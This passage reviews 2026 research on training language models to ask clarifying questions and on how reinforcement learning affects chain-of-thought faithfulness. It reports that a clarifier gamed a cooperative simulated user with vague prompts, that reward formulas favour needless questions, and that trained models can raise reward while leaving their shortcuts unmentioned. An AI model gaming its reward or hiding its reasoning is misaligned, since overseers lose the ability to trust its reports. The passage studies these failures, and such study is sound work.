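Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, put the questions inside the chain of thought. Their method, Proactive Interactive Reasoning (PIR), first teaches a reasoning model by example to stop partway, ask the user something and continue with the reply. They made the 4,000 training examples as follows:

1. DeepSeek R1 writes a chain of thought for an open-ended request, and a program splits it into steps of about a sentence.
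2. The program scores each step by how improbable its words were.
3. It picks the highest-scoring steps as places for a question.
4. Another language model writes a question for each place, along with a user's reply.

For a step $s$ with $|s|$ tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$, the score is

$$U(s)=-\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_i \log p(z_i\mid \text{everything before } z_i).$$

The score rises at the name if R1 writes "The user probably means Sam Lee" when it could almost as easily have written "Sam Ortiz". It also rises at an unusual choice of words or a difficult piece of arithmetic, and the user can't help with either. The score can also miss a serious gap, since a step scores low whenever R1 is confident, even about a goal the user never gave.

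Another weakness is that the prompt for writing the replies in these examples requires every reply to agree with R1's final answer. If R1 had assumed Sam Lee, the invented user would confirm Sam Lee. The examples therefore teach a model where to put a question, but hardly ever show an answer that overturns the reasoning.

This may explain what happened after the first stage. In one test, a simulated user asked for the maximum of $x-y$ "given some equation". The model asked for the equation and received it, but then went back to reasoning about the vague original request and made up its own equation.

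### Rewarding a helpful question

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The model attempts each task several times, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. A small Llama model plays the user. It has access to the full goal, but its prompt discourages volunteering details and calls for occasional mistakes.

A wrong final answer earns nothing. A correct answer earns a base reward $S$, plus a bonus if the model asked at least one question. With $n$ rounds of questions and a maximum of $N$, the total for a correct answer is

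$$R=S\left(1+\frac{N-n}{N-1}\,H\right),$$

where $H$ is a language model's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1. The bonus is absent when $n=0$.

With $S=1$, $N=5$ and a judge's rating of 0.8, a correct answer earns 1 without a question, 1.8 after one question and 1.4 after three. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for asking first, as long as the judge finds the question at all helpful, although Chen and colleagues argue that it rewards direct answers to clear requests. An assistant that would have sent the report to the right Sam anyway can nearly double its reward by checking. A value-of-information calculation would count that question as a loss, since it takes the user's time without changing the outcome.

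The trained model, PIR, asked for clarification more often than GPT-4o. On a set of questions about short passages, PIR asked for clarification on about 49% of the ambiguous questions and 29% of the clear ones, compared with about 15% and 4% for GPT-4o. The gap between ambiguous and clear questions was 20 percentage points for PIR and 11 for GPT-4o, so PIR was somewhat better at choosing when to ask, but most of the difference between the two models is that PIR asks more.

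The results on the three main tasks, all starting from deliberately vague requests, were:

| Model | Mathematics (accuracy) | Code (pass rate) | Document editing (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best conversational baseline | 22.9% | 19.7% | 28.0 |
| Reasoning model before training, no user | 15.2% | 9.1% | 34.9 |
| After the first stage, with a user | 9.7% | 9.1% | 24.8 |
| After both stages, answering its own questions | 20.8% | 10.9% | 41.1 |
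| After both stages, with a user | 32.7% | 22.9% | 41.4 |

In mathematics and code, the user's replies clearly helped. In document editing, where BLEU measures overlap with a reference text, they made almost no difference, because the model did just as well when it made up the replies itself. Yet the judge rated the document questions as the most helpful of the three sets, at 0.66, compared with 0.44 for mathematics and 0.46 for code. A question can evidently look helpful to a judge without improving the outcome. (The lead over the baseline in document editing is also inflated, since the baselines' scores were averages over all their drafts.)

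Training also shortened the reasoning. In mathematics, the model used 1,700 tokens per task instead of 3,610. Eight members of the research group compared PIR with the original reasoning model on problems with a missing premise. They preferred PIR in 52% of comparisons and the original in 20%. One of their complaints was that PIR sometimes explained at length why information was missing before asking for it.

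That complaint and the published examples suggest that the model writes about the gap. They don't show it listing several goals and comparing questions that would distinguish between them, and the reward doesn't require this. Chen and colleagues report that as the number of training examples grew from 1,000 to 4,000, the sentences before the model's questions became more uncertain. They conclude that uncertainty drives the asking, but they didn't compare those sentences with ones that weren't followed by a question.

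### Rewarding what the reply reveals

In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with a calculation. They used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent uses software tools to change orders or flights. After each tool call, a second, much smaller model called the clarifier reads the conversation and either writes a question for the user or decides that none is needed.

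During training, the researchers know the user's true goal $G$, which they write out as a sentence or two. They feed this text to the clarifier one token at a time and record how probable it finds each token, once with only the conversation $x$ and once with the question $q$ and the reply $a$ added. If the goal has $L$ tokens, the reward is

$$R=\frac{1}{L}\bigl[\log P(G\mid x,q,a)-\log P(G\mid x)\bigr].$$

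In one example, a customer wanted to exchange black sneakers for grey leather ones and pay with a gift card. When the clarifier asked her to confirm the exchange, the average log-probability of her goal fell from −3.26 to −3.32, giving a reward of about −0.05. When it asked how she wanted to pay, she gave the gift card number, and the average rose to −2.62. The reward was 0.65, meaning each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as probable on average. Not asking always earns a reward of 0, so the clarifier does better by staying silent than by asking for a pointless confirmation.

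This is information gain measured after the fact, for one user and one reply. Leaving out the division by $L$, the Sam example shows how it relates to the expected gain. If the user means Lee, the reply raises his probability from 0.8 to 1 and earns $\log_2(1/0.8)=0.32$ bits. If the user means Ortiz, it earns $\log_2(1/0.2)=2.32$ bits. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is

$$0.8\times0.32+0.2\times2.32=0.72,$$

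exactly the expected gain calculated earlier. Over many users, training therefore favours questions with a high expected gain, and the clarifier never has to imagine the replies itself.

Like any measure of information gain, the reward doesn't measure how much the answer matters, so it would still rank the question about the format above the one about the recipient. Details that take many unpredictable tokens to write, such as a gift card number, can earn a higher reward than a name that would change the whole task. Training is also not always necessary, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' program beat a fine-tuned model on household tasks without being trained.

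The clarifier also learned to exploit the standard simulated user by repeatedly asking questions like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" The simulated user was so cooperative that it responded by revealing the next part of its goal. Deng and colleagues then trained with a stricter simulator, which answers vague questions with "No, that's all" and gives details only when asked for them specifically.

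### Results with tools

With Qwen3-8B as the agent, training reduced the clarifier's questions from 4.2 to 1.3 per task. With the trained clarifier, the agent succeeded on 18.3% of retail tasks and 17.3% of airline tasks, compared with 16.5% and 14.3% without a clarifier. These gains are small, about two of the 115 retail tasks and one or two of the 50 airline tasks. But there was little room for improvement, since the agent averaged only 18% even when the user stated the entire goal at the start.

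Stronger agents benefited more. DeepSeek-V3.2's average rose from 33.3% to 39.7%. Across five agents, the paper reports an average gain of 3.7 percentage points, though its figures for the individual agents give an average of 3.4. The clarifier was trained only on retail tasks but produced larger gains on airline tasks, which suggests that it learned more than which retail details to request.

A version trained on a language model's ratings of question quality matched it on retail tasks but scored 8% on airline tasks, well below the agent with no clarifier. As in PIR's document editing, high ratings did not reliably indicate useful questions.

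The study shows that the clarifier asked fewer questions and timed them better, but gives no evidence that it lists or compares goals. The clarifier's thinking mode was on, but the paper prints only its questions. The reward depends on the probability of the one true goal, so a clarifier can score well without naming an alternative.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that it helps to reward the decision to ask separately from the usefulness of the question. Their method, CIGAsk, scores a question by how much the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. It adds a bonus for asking about a request labelled ambiguous, and a penalty for answering an ambiguous request without asking or for asking about a clear one. On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked about 87% of the ambiguous requests and 26% of the clear ones. Without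 the bonus and penalty, it asked about only 17% and 4%, so rewarding useful questions alone did not make it ask often enough.

The results also depended on which model calculated the probabilities. CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model from before this training. When Li and colleagues instead let the model in training score its own questions, as Deng and colleagues do, it asked questions on only 23% of the ambiguous requests and its answers got much worse. Self-scoring may therefore be risky, but each version had only one training run, and Deng and colleagues saw no such collapse.

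### Making the model write a list

Other methods give the reasoning a fixed place in the output. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses separate markers for reasoning about uncertainty and for questions, and has a language model judge the questions. *BASIS* (2026) has the model write out the user's beliefs and profile before it proposes a solution, and rewards all three. Saparina and Lapata train a model to list possible readings of a request and lower its reward for extra readings when the request is clear, but the model never has to choose a question.

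*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing whether training connects a written list to the decision. Its agents solve visual puzzles, such as finding which cup hides an object. Before each action, the agent writes a line such as "Possible: cups 2, 4", then either looks for more evidence or answers. A program tracks exactly which answers the evidence still allows. It rewards the agent for looking further while several remain and for answering once only one does, with nothing extra for a lucky guess.

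Before training, the three models often answered even when the evidence was insufficient and their own lists included several possibilities. They did this on 3% to 68% of such turns, depending on the model and task. After training, they did it on at most 2.2%, and their average accuracy rose from 29% to 43%.

Training mainly taught the agents to keep looking while their list still held more than one possibility. Overall, the lists did not become consistently more accurate, and the agents did not get better at choosing what to look at next. A similar change would keep an assistant from sending the report while its reasoning still names both Sams, but it would not help the assistant think of Ortiz in the first place or ask about him before asking about the format. The puzzles also have a fixed set of answers and exact rules, which users' goals rarely have.

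### What the reward does to faithfulness

A reward for the outcome doesn't directly pressure a model to make its reasoning look good, nor does it require the reasoning to be complete. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that faithfulness rises at first under such training and then levels off. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that faithfulness generally fell in models that work with images and text, even as training improved accuracy. According to *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), standard reinforcement learning can also raise the reward while the model leaves the shortcuts it uses largely unmentioned. In a clarifying assistant, the shortcut might be to ask a question of any kind because doing so tends to increase the reward, as it does under PIR's formula.

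Rewarding the wording of the reasoning carries a different risk. The review warns that reward models can score plausible-sounding explanations above faithful ones. If a judge gave points for naming two recipients and weighing them, a model could learn to write that passage before a question it would have asked anyway.

Sin and colleagues' experiments show a less obvious effect. They trained one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, with a reward for its actions alone and again with an added reward for accurate lists. The last two columns show how often it answered when its list named a single possibility:

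| Reward | Lists that were exactly right | Answered, evidence left one possibility | Answered, evidence left several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 39% | 83% | 44% |
| Actions and lists | 57% | 98% | 95% |

When only its actions were rewarded, the model held back much more often if its list was wrongly narrow than if it was rightly narrow. The list looked equally settled in both cases, so something missing from the list must have affected the decision. The model may have mentioned its doubts in the reasoning it writes before the list. With the added reward, it nearly always acted as the list implied, whether the list was right or wrong.

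The list had become a better guide to what the model would do, but the model's accuracy on the training games barely changed, and on unfamiliar kitchen tasks it fell from 55.5% to 45.8%. When Sin and colleagues rewarded only the lists, accuracy on the kitchen tasks was 19.7%, below the 34% the model had scored before training.

Rewarding faithfulness directly has proved difficult. Mendi and Bent rewarded their model when disrupting its reasoning changed its decision about whether to speak, but its faithfulness did not improve. They suggest the model could earn the reward by depending on having some reasoning, whatever it contained. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), rewards for correctness and for faithfulness each worked alone, but a model trained on their sum learned little of either. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps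 the reward unchanged and instead changes how training updates the model, so that information from the prompt has to pass through the chain of thought to reach the answer. Models trained this way disclosed more of their shortcuts.
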